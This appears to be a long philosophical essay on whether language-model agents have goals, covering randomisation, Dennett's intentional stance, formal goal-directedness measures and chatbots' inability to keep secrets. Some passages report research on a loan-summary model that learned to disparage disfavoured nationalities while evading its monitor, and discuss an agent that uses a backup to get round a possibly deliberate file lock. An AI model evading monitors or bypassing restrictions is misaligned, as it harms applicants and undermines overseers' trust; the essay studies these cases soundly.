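An agent can also have a reason to want randomness, rather than just put up with it. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. *Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) presents the game as a penalty kick, in which the goalkeeper wants to dive the same way as the ball and the kicker wants him to dive the other way. Suppose the kicker shoots left with probability p and the goalkeeper saves every shot he guesses correctly. Diving left then saves a share p of the shots, and diving right saves 1 − p. A goalkeeper who knows p will dive whichever way saves more. The kicker can keep the share saved down to one half only by shooting each way half the time and leaving no pattern to exploit.

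Standard decision theory gives this idea less support than one might expect. Suppose the kicker thinks there is a 60% chance of the goalkeeper diving left. Shooting right will score 60% of the time, while tossing a fair coin will score 50% (half of 60% plus half of 40%). The value of a random mixture is an average of the values of its options, so it can't be higher than that of the best option. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, explains that the standard theory therefore permits a coin toss only between options the agent ranks equally, and never requires one. He also mentions a comic strip in which Donald Duck drives the wrong way down a road after tossing a coin, and is fined for letting the coin decide.

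Icard nevertheless thinks there are two good reasons to randomise. One is that an agent may not know what to do, and the best option it can think of may involve randomising. A kicker who suspects that the goalkeeper is better at guessing can at least guarantee even odds by randomising. The other reason is limited memory, which can make randomising useful even to an agent that is ideally rational in every other way. For example, suppose a delivery robot has to walk past one door and enter the next, but the doors look identical and it can't remember whether it has already passed one. Any fixed rule fails, because always entering takes the robot through the first door and always walking on takes it past both. If it enters each door with probability p, it succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is one half.

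Suppose two copies of a language model receive the same prompt and each has to pick one of two servers, but the task fails if they pick the same one. Under greedy decoding, they will always pick the same server, barring rounding differences. If they sample independently with even odds, they will pick different servers half the time. Here the random step helps the copies succeed at the task.

An agent that acts on the result of a random device gives up what Icard calls "at least some agential authority" over what it does. *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions* (Shao, 2025) likewise describes the agent as delegating the final selection, and defends this as rational. But delegating can itself be a choice. A penalty kicker who tosses a coin so that the goalkeeper can't predict his shot is trying to score, and his goal explains why he tosses the coin, but not which way it lands.

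A language model doesn't usually choose whether to randomize its output, because whoever runs it sets the temperature. But an agent that can run programs could choose to randomize when it faces an opponent, by generating a random number and acting on the result. It could do this even under greedy decoding, and would have good reason to, because an opponent with an exact copy of the agent and its input could otherwise run the copy first and predict its move.

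## If rerunning the program predicts it exactly, what do goals explain?

We can predict an agent by running an exact copy with the same input and seed, without knowing what the agent wants or whether it wants anything. This raises a doubt about goals that has little to do with freedom. If we can predict every token by rerunning the program, a goal looks like a vague description of something we could know exactly.

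### Three ways to predict

The same doubt arises about people, since their bodies obey the laws of physics. To answer it, Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do.

When we take the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook roughly does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. When we take the *design stance*, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they will need physics if the clock has been filled with liquid helium. When we take the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that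 it will act to get what it wants.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in many situations really has beliefs and desires. He considers the objection that everything would then qualify. We could say that the lectern in a lecture hall wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew it would and invented the desire to match. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests preventing such inventions by requiring that the beliefs and desires also predict behaviour in new kinds of situation.

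The intentional stance usually gives coarse predictions. Nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but someone who knows the trader may be sure that it won't be utilities today. Rerunning a language model gives exact predictions. It belongs to the design stance because it involves following the program's arithmetic, without considering the chips or attributing beliefs or desires to the model.

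### What the Martians miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged Dennett to imagine Martians who know physics so well that they can predict every human movement from the particles alone. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, the problem is that a person would then have beliefs relative to us but not relative to the Martians.

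Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways, and the market would have reacted the same way to all of them. Martians who don't see this have missed something real. Dennett says we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact.

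He also imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what happens next as they listen to Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Her caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

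The Martians could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had moved differently, and find that thousands of other movements lead to the same trade. They would then have all the facts from which the pattern follows. But the movements needn't resemble one another physically, so the Martians still couldn't say what they have in common, which is that each is a way of ordering the shares.

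### An agent and a locked file

Suppose a manager asks an agent for the March sales total. The agent tries to open a spreadsheet and gets an error because another user has locked it. It then finds last night's backup, adds up the figures and reports the total. An engineer who has recorded the seed and the conditions can reproduce this run exactly. The table compares what we can predict from that rerun with what we can predict from the hypothesis that the agent is trying to find the total.

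| Situation | From the rerun | From the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Every command, down to the spelling | That the agent will get the total somehow |
| The seed is different | Nothing | The same aim, perhaps by another route |
| The spreadsheet is open | Nothing | It reads the spreadsheet and ignores the backup |
| The backup is missing | Nothing | It tries another source, or reports that it can't get the figure |
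| The manager's message includes the total | Nothing | It has no reason to open the file |
| An irrelevant file is locked | Nothing | It leaves that file alone |

The engineer could run the program in each of the other situations and would get a more accurate answer every time. But each run covers only one situation, which the engineer has to set up first. The hypothesis about the goal covers all the situations at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and explains what such different commands have in common.

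The goal explanation might also be wrong, because the agent may have learned only to look for a copy after a "locked" message. This second explanation fits the original run just as well, but it predicts that the agent will give up when there is no copy and will look for copies of locked files it doesn't need.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make a similar distinction using the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when the owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

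Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. This could be a plan to hide something or a reflex, and they expect it is a reflex because the training was so narrow. We could reproduce the summary by rerunning the model and still not know which it was.

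### List's stricter test

Dennett is willing to say that a chess computer leaves your knight alone because it doesn't want to lose its rook. List is stricter, and counts a system as an agent that makes choices only if that description is what he calls explanatorily indispensable, meaning that we can't explain what the system does without it.

A chess computer scores the legal moves and plays the best one. We can describe this as choosing, but List points out that we can also describe the computer as a system whose states are board positions, with a fixed rule that takes each position to the next. This description mentions no goals or options, and he thinks it explains the play equally well. Similarly, a thermostat can be described as a mechanical device that switches the heating on and off. He concludes that we don't need goals or options to explain what either one does.

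The thermostat clearly fails, because we can state its whole rule in a sentence. The chess computer is less clear. Chess has far too many positions to cover one by one, so in practice we state the computer's rule by saying that it plays the move with the highest score. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the scoring function to define the rule, we may still be describing the computer as choosing.

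Language models make the difficulty worse. We can describe one as a system whose state is the text so far and whose rule, the forward pass plus the decoder, turns each text into the next. Anyone who downloads an open model has the whole rule. If having such a description were enough to fail the test, every language model would fail, and so would people if physicists could write down the equations for a brain.

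List avoids this result by asking whether the other description *explains* as much. For a language model it currently doesn't, since the rule consists of billions of numbers and nobody can tell from them why the agent went to the backup. Angelou (2024), in *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, argues on such grounds that the intentional stance is practically indispensable for these models, since knowing about their layers and graphics cards hardly helps anyone get useful work out of them. One reader commented that the stance still fails when models hallucinate, leaving "shocking gaps" in what it can predict.

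If a model has goals only because nobody can read its weights, it will lose those goals once researchers learn to read the weights, even if the model hasn't changed. A better version of the test is whether someone who *could* read the computation would still need to mention the goal. List's comparison with software suggests that they might, since engineers understand computer hardware very well but still have to talk about programs to explain what a computer is doing. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) goes further, arguing that attempts to find beliefs and desires inside models are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour.

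On this version, the answer depends on the language model. Suppose the agent gets the sales total whether the obstacle is a lock, a missing backup or a broken database connection. Someone reading its weights would have a different calculation for each case, and would need the goal to explain why the agent gets the total in all of them. They would have no such reason to mention a goal when explaining why a model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star".

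### Harmless shorthand or real attitudes?

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned against taking mental descriptions of machines too seriously. Saying that a phone thinks we are in the car park does no harm because nobody takes it literally. But language models are so humanlike in conversation that people easily forget such descriptions are shorthand. Shanahan says that asking a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to follow that question in human writing.

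He separates the bare model, which only predicts sequences, from the system built around it. He thinks it is a mistake even to ask whether the bare model has beliefs, but that it makes sense to ask about the whole system. He still concludes that a simple question-answering program has no beliefs, because it has no way to check its words against the world. He doesn't rule out beliefs or intentions for other systems.

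The agent with the locked file meets more of Shanahan's requirements than his 2022 example did. It tries to open the file, gets an error, and responds by doing something else. This gives the whole system of model, decoder and tools a limited connection with the world.

Many people make the sceptical case less carefully, by calling language models "just" autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply in *Going Whole Hog* that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is just that and has no value. The sceptic would have to show that text prediction explains everything these systems do without mental descriptions, and Cappelen and Dever say that nobody knows how to show this. Their reply answers a bad argument against attributing goals to language models, but it doesn't show that the models have goals.

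The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend *objective interpretationism* in their 2025 work on what language models want. Goldstein summarised the view in a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr. On this view, tectonic plates exist if the best theory of geology includes them, which it does if they help to explain the geological data. Likewise, beliefs and desires exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, and they needn't correspond to separate structures inside the system. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasise in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that a view of this kind doesn't require consciousness. It allows even very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires.

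The blogger replied that geologists infer from their data that plates exist as things with causes and effects. The main dispute is whether beliefs and desires can have that status when nothing in particular inside the system corresponds to them. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets this dispute aside by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief the way interpretationists define a belief, but only as a stipulated term and not as a theory of belief. A quasi-desire is as useful as a desire for predicting what an agent will do about a locked file.

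### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

Even if the intentional stance is legitimate, we may not be able to use it to determine which goals a model has. According to Smith and colleagues, if we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can infer the third. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, so we can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure of both its desires and its beliefs, and one action can fit many combinations of the two.

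Suppose an agent assigns a value of 2 to finishing the task and −*c* to getting around a deliberate restriction. If it thinks the lock is deliberate with probability *p*, it will use the backup whenever *p* × *c* is less than 2.

| | Scrupulous agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of getting round a deliberate restriction | 10 | 1 |
| Probability that the lock is deliberate | 0.05 | 0.5 |
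| Expected cost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What it does | Uses the backup | Uses the backup |
| What it does once sure the lock is deliberate | Stops | Uses the backup |

The two agents act alike at first, but a company would much rather employ the scrupulous one. The natural test is to tell the agent that the lock is deliberate, but with a language model this may change more than that one belief. Smith and colleagues point out that context easily alters what models seem to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. An agent that stops might be scrupulous, or it might be playing the part it thinks the message calls for.

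Conversation alone provides little evidence of a model's goals, because the model's statements are also its only actions. People reveal themselves when they act against what they say. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that use tools because their actions can also contradict their statements. If an agent says it respects restrictions and then opens the backup of a file it knows to be off limits, we learn something about it that we would not have learned from any interview.

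Some uncertainty might remain however much evidence we collect. If someone says they left their keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Dennett accepts this for people, and allows that two interpretations of a person might be equally good. Usually such interpretations differ only in detail. It would matter much more if the scrupulous and careless interpretations of an agent stayed equally good after every test, because then there would be no fact about whether the agent respects restrictions. Smith and colleagues leave open whether current models have this more serious problem or we only lack evidence about them.

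### Is a useful pattern a real one?

A sceptic can grant that goals are useful for prediction and still deny that they are real, because usefulness depends on the user. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, responds with six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. One program made all of them by printing a row of black bars and adding different amounts of noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise is light, describing the bars and listing the dots that don't fit takes fewer. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that mentioning the bars saves no bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found it.

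People's interests affect which patterns they look for, but not whether one description is shorter than another. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, abstract points that physicists take seriously because they help describe real forces. He contrasts these with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. This point is well defined but useless, like the lectern's desire to stay where it is.

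A rerun also relies on a compressed description. Given the weights, a prompt and a seed can reproduce a log thousands of tokens long. But seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 billion bytes, so if logs average 10,000 bytes, this description saves space only when there are more than 1.4 million logs. We can state the goal in under a hundred bytes. That statement doesn't reproduce the logs word for word, but it captures what they have in common, and Dennett notes that an inexact copy is often all we want. The goal and the program can both describe real patterns, because the same data can contain more than one.

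This is a good answer to the objection that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation, but it doesn't show that every real pattern is a goal. An agent's logs are also easier to compress because they are mostly in English, and that isn't a goal. To pursue a goal, even in the undemanding sense that applies to a cat, the agent has to vary what it does in ways that keep leading to the same outcome. The pattern also wouldn't satisfy Keshet, who wants the agent's states to mean something to the agent itself.

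### What a different decoder would change

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling doesn't change most of these disputes. It doesn't give Shanahan's question-answering program a way to check its words or reveal whether an agent that uses the backup is scrupulous or careless. List's chess computer wouldn't pass his test even if it broke ties at random, because he also counts explanations in terms of chance, like those physicists give for the diffusion of heat, as explanations without agency.

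Sampling affects the exact predictor only if the randomness is real. With a recorded seed, a sampled run is as predictable as a greedy one. If the draws came from radioactive decay, an exact description would also have to include their outcomes. For the support agent's choice among four actions at temperature 1, this takes about 1.4 bits on average (the sum of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over the four probabilities). If the decay is not physically determined in advance, even the Martians couldn't predict which action the agent would take, but the hypothesis about its goal would predict as much as before.

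However, decoding can destroy the pattern. At a high enough temperature, the agent with the locked file writes gibberish whatever the manager asked for. Its logs then resemble the noisiest of Dennett's pictures, and an observer who takes the intentional stance finds no pattern in its behaviour, even though the weights are the same. Moderate sampling preserves the pattern. An agent that reads the backup on one run and queries the database on the next, and gets the total both times, can still be described as trying to find the total.

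## Do formal measures of goal-directedness change with the decoding method?

Dennett's idea is that something has goals if assuming them helps to predict its behavior. Several groups of researchers have turned this idea into a calculation, and some of their methods give a different result for the same model when its operator switches from sampling to greedy decoding.

### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is pursuing a particular outcome than by giving every available action the same probability.

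A system can pursue a goal badly, so they allow for every degree of competence. For each level of success that is possible, they take the policy (the rule, possibly probabilistic, that links situations to actions) that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. The one that best fits the system's behaviour supplies the predictions. For a single decision,

MEG = max E[log₂ q(D | S)] − log₂(1/n)

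S is what the system observes, D is its action, and n is the number of actions available. The maximum is over policies q that are as random as possible, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Suppose it moves towards the cheese with probability p, whichever side the cheese is on. The best-fitting policy then also has probability p, and the formula becomes

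MEG = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always takes the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that takes the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.28 bits, or 0.19 in the natural-logarithm units that MacDermott and colleagues use.

The best-fitting policies apply a softmax to how good each action's consequences are. Some of the random utility models that economists fit to people's choices have the same form. A sampler also uses a softmax, but applies it to token scores.

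In the next example, a language model steers the mouse, with one token for each direction. The table gives the MEG of two models at different decoding settings. At temperature 1, one model takes the cheese in 80% of runs and the other in 51%.

| Decoding | 80% model | 51% model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.08 bits | 0.0001 bits |
| Temperature 1 | 0.28 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.68 bits | 0.0012 bits |
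| Greedy | 1 bit | 1 bit |

At temperature 1, the first model's score is nearly a thousand times the second's. Under greedy decoding, both get the maximum score, so a nearly indifferent model appears fully directed toward the cheese.

A model that takes the cheese in 49% of runs always goes the other way under greedy decoding, but it still scores 1 bit, because MEG gives the same score to a policy that always gets the worst outcome as to one that always gets the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives the first kind of policy a negative score. With that variant, raising the rate from 49% to 51% changes the greedy score from −1 to 1, but the sampled score by less than a thousandth of a bit.

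This needn't be a fault in the measure, because the score describes the whole system, including the decoder. If the greedy system heads for the cheese wherever we put it, anyone predicting its behaviour should assume that it is trying to reach the cheese. It would be wrong to conclude that the model itself strongly favours the cheese, but someone who can read the model's probabilities won't make that mistake.

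### One situation is too few

The 51% model in the table has the same small preference for the cheese on both sides. A real model with only a weak preference for the cheese is more likely to favour it in some situations and not in others, depending on the wording of the prompt or on rounding errors. Suppose we test such a model under greedy decoding in 100 situations that differ only in irrelevant ways, and it takes the cheese in 51 of them. The best-fitting policy now takes the cheese with probability 0.51, so the score is 0.0003 bits, the same as for the 51% model under sampling. If the model takes the cheese in all 100, its small preference is consistent across the situations and the score stays at 1 bit.

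Fixing the seed causes the same problem as greedy decoding. With one seed and one situation, the model does the same thing every time, and MEG is 1 bit whether the model takes the cheese or avoids it. Moving the cheese helps here too. Suppose the sampler always places "left" before "right" on the line from 0 to 1, and we run the 80% model with the cheese on each side, using the same seed both times.

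| Draw fixed by the seed | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right | MEG over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Goes left, gets it | Goes left, misses it | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Goes left, gets it | Goes right, gets it | 1 bit |
| Above 0.8 | Goes right, misses it | Goes right, gets it | 0 |

For the 51% model, the middle row covers only draws between 0.49 and 0.51, so 98% of seeds give it a score of 0, and two situations are nearly always enough to show its indifference. For the 80% model, a single seed gives either 0 or 1 bit, never the 0.28 bits that describe its behaviour overall. To get 0.28, a tester has to pool the choices from many seeds before calculating the score. Averaging the separate scores would give 0.6, because each comes from a policy fitted to a single seed.

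Varying the situation makes sense for other reasons, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does it by changing an agent's surroundings in controlled ways.

### Lack of ability and lack of effort

MacDermott and colleagues found that random errors lower MEG in a small simulated world where a player has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. They made the player depart from its best move at random, at rates from 10% to 90%, and its MEG score fell towards zero as the rate rose. But a low MEG score could mean either that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able.

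Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the system's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. They estimate R* by testing the system on each part of the task separately. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements of height that were only roughly right but could be repeated. Every model they tested took fewer measurements per block than it did when measuring was the whole task. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once.

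This score also depends on decoding. If the mouse can get the cheese every time, the 80% model scores 0.6, the 51% model scores 0.02, and both score 1 under greedy decoding. The dependence should be weaker in tasks like the towers, though. If sampling errors also make a model's measurements less accurate when measuring is its only task, they lower both R* and R, so the ratio changes less.

### Every deterministic system fits some goal

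MEG also depends on which outcome we choose. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the outcome is its own actions and we can choose any utility function. A language model under greedy decoding would then count as fully directed towards writing exactly the text it writes. They conclude that scoring a model against its own text isn't very informative. For a support agent, it would be better to use an effect of the text, such as whether the customer gets a refund.

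McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a related result that seems to make determinism very important. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any inputs and tries to describe it as an ideally rational agent, with beliefs about its surroundings and a goal. Every system fits at least one such description, though it may be trivial. But a description can fit one system alone only if that system is deterministic. Otherwise, some other behaviour would serve the goal equally well, given the same beliefs.

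Zollman's point about coin tosses is that if choosing at random between two actions is ideal, always choosing either one is ideal too. A goal that describes the random system therefore describes a deterministic system that always picks one of those actions equally well. For a deterministic system, however, we can always devise a goal that only its exact behaviour serves best.

The theorem doesn't show that only deterministic systems have goals. It applies to every deterministic system, including a clock, and the goal that singles out a clock may be as empty as the lectern's desire to stay where it is. McGregor and colleagues also note that the only best policy for a system with limited memory can be random, as it was for the delivery robot that couldn't tell two doors apart.

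### Would it act differently if its actions did something else?

Because it is so easy to find a goal that merely fits a system's behavior, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't an agent by itself either, because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process of designing it as an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built something else.

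They illustrate the test with a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right but slips to the opposite side 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these figures swap. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had time to learn about the ice, will start choosing left. If it stops adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

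We could test the support agent by telling it that two of its commands have swapped effects, so that the escalation command now looks up orders. If it is trying to look up the order, it should switch to the escalation command. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually isn't an agent in their sense after training, because it can no longer adapt. A language model's weights are frozen too, but its context can include a description of the change.

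Their definition allows randomness but doesn't require it. Formally, a decision rule is a deterministic function of what the agent observes and a noise variable. Sampling uses the noise variable and greedy decoding ignores it, but a system can adapt with either method.

The decoder can still affect the result of a particular test. Suppose that when we tell a model about the new ice, its probability of choosing to go right falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Under sampling, it chooses right less often than before. Under greedy decoding, it still chooses right every time. We could fairly say that the greedy system has failed to adapt, since it now misses the cheese 70% of the time, although a more drastic change might still make it switch.

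### Intention and the private seed

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) applies similar reasoning to intent. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, a dentist who drills a decayed tooth intends to remove the decay, because the dentist would be just as happy to leave the tooth alone if that were also guaranteed to get rid of the decay. The pain is a side effect, because the dentist would still want to drill even if leaving the tooth alone were guaranteed to hurt.

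In this framework, every policy is formally deterministic. Ward and colleagues represent an agent that acts at random by giving it a "private random seed" as an input. They define intention relative to a *setting*, which fixes every chance event, including the seed. In one of their examples, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a signal doesn't get through and a submarine happens to go there anyway, the spy hasn't intentionally caused this, because it would have happened whatever the spy did.

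The definition gives sensible answers for a support agent that samples. Suppose the agent's only goal is to get the customer a refund, and it can do so by either looking up the order or escalating the case. In a setting where the random draw is 0.30, it looks up the order, and in one where the draw is 0.70, it escalates. The agent intends the refund in both settings, because if the refund were certain anyway, doing nothing would be just as good. In the second setting, it also intends to involve a human colleague as a means to the refund. If the draw makes it write "Hello" instead of "Hi", it doesn't intend the difference, because the greeting doesn't affect the refund. Greedy decoding is the case in which the policy ignores the draw.

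Ward and colleagues infer intent from behaviour by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does. They apply this to an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end, so it didn't intend to get the coin. They also told GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew some aspirin. It told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help.

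With sampling, one reply to each message is weak evidence. Counting only changes of meaning filters out differences in wording, but meaning can also vary by chance. If a model recommended aspirin in 30% of runs whether or not an ambulance was coming, there would still be a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of getting this pair of replies. Greedy decoding removes that risk, but any extra sentence might change the reply when the top two tokens are almost equally likely. A tester could check for this by adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

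In another of their examples, the test goes wrong for reasons unrelated to decoding. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

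### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A *device* follows a table that gives an action for each immediate circumstance, while an *agent* tries to reach a goal. Either may sometimes act at random. The paper starts with even odds on the two explanations, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each from the movements of a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons.

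When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the probability that it was a device was almost 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 900 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. All these movements were perfectly regular, so regularity doesn't distinguish agents from devices here. Efficiency wasn't required either, since a triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent.

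The method gave a probability of 0.92 that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device. This figure is less decisive than it sounds, because the calculation considers only agents and devices, and neither explanation predicted the moves as well as giving each a probability of one in four. The method uses only the moves, so it would give the same answer if a seeded generator had produced the same moves.

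Kenton and colleagues object that this approach has little information to use when a system makes only one simple choice, and that it may count a well-placed rock as an agent because it considers only what the system actually does. Both objections seem right, and they also apply to MEG, at least when a tester uses too few situations.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think formal scores of goal-directedness measure only how well a formal model fits a system, and they support this with variations on the mouse example.

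In one example, the maze contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good, so we can't distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. The definition of MEG handles this case better than the paper suggests. If all policies do equally well, only one level of success is attainable, and the most random policy that attains it chooses uniformly at random. Assuming the goal therefore never predicts the mouse's moves better than guessing does, so every mouse scores 0.

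Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, and that a system can be goal-directed without showing such evidence. Someone who searches an empty drawer for their keys wants the keys, but to tell that they do, we have to see how they act when the keys are in one drawer and not in another.

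In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict depends on how we set up the problem, since we could treat the two directions as leading to different but equally good states. But MEG is still 0 in that case. It can rise only if we also consider other goals, such as reaching the black hole from the left, and a different result is reasonable then because we are asking a different question. They suggest that the score used by Everitt and colleagues might help with such cases. That score is undefined here, because acting at random already achieves the best possible result and the formula divides zero by zero.

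Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can swap the cheese or feed the mouse first, but however many tests we run, more than one goal will fit all the results. The same is true of people, but we can still find out that someone wants lunch.

They also point out that the calculations become unmanageable when two mice have to anticipate each other. This is a serious practical limit for agents that deal with people and other agents, but something can be hard to calculate without depending on who is observing it.

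*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether something is an agent depends on prior commitments, such as where we draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Kenton and colleagues likewise accept that their method's results can depend on the choice of variables. But this dependence need not prevent measurement, since speed also depends on a frame of reference and we can measure it once we have chosen one.

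Whether the score changes with the decoding method depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system includes the decoder, the 51% model scores 0.0003 bits at temperature 1 and 1 bit under greedy decoding. If the system is the model alone, and we treat its probabilities at temperature 1 as its policy, it scores 0.0003 bits whichever decoder is used. Including the decoder is right for predicting where the mouse will go, but excluding it is more useful for finding out how much the model's own computation favours the cheese.

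## Do varying answers show that a system has no settled goal?

A model that samples can give a different answer each time someone asks the same question. One might conclude that it hasn't settled on anything, and so has no goal. The best-known argument for this conclusion uses a game of twenty questions.

### A chatbot that never picked an object

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a player who asks a chatbot to think of an object without saying what it is. After some yes-or-no questions, the player gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits everything it has said. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. This wouldn't happen if it had picked an object at the start.

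They think the same is true of the character a chatbot plays. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and the model maintains a distribution over them that narrows as the text grows. A character can appear to have goals, but in their view the model itself has none.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a chatbot can't keep a secret choice if it has only the visible conversation to go on. Suppose it hosts a game of Hangman and the board shows _A_E. The word could be GAME or CAKE. If the player guesses G, the chatbot must say yes if it chose GAME and no if it chose CAKE. But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the chatbot's probability of saying yes is the same too.

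They also tested four open models by copying each game after four turns. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the board. When the models had only the visible conversation, they confirmed the word they had named and no other in 2–12% of games. When they could also keep their private reasoning from turn to turn, they did so in 82–98%. Private reasoning helped less when the models played patients with a secret illness, and one model was consistent in only 16% of those conversations.

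Commercial products can fail in the same way. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* reports five games that Kocakir and Ugurdag played in November 2026, in which ChatGPT's voice mode claimed to have chosen a five-digit number. ChatGPT contradicted itself in all five. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the player guessed 73685, it replied that only two digits were right. Some newer services keep a model's reasoning between turns, so a model could record its choice there. Shanahan and colleagues suggested a hidden monologue for this purpose in 2023.

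### What a fixed seed adds

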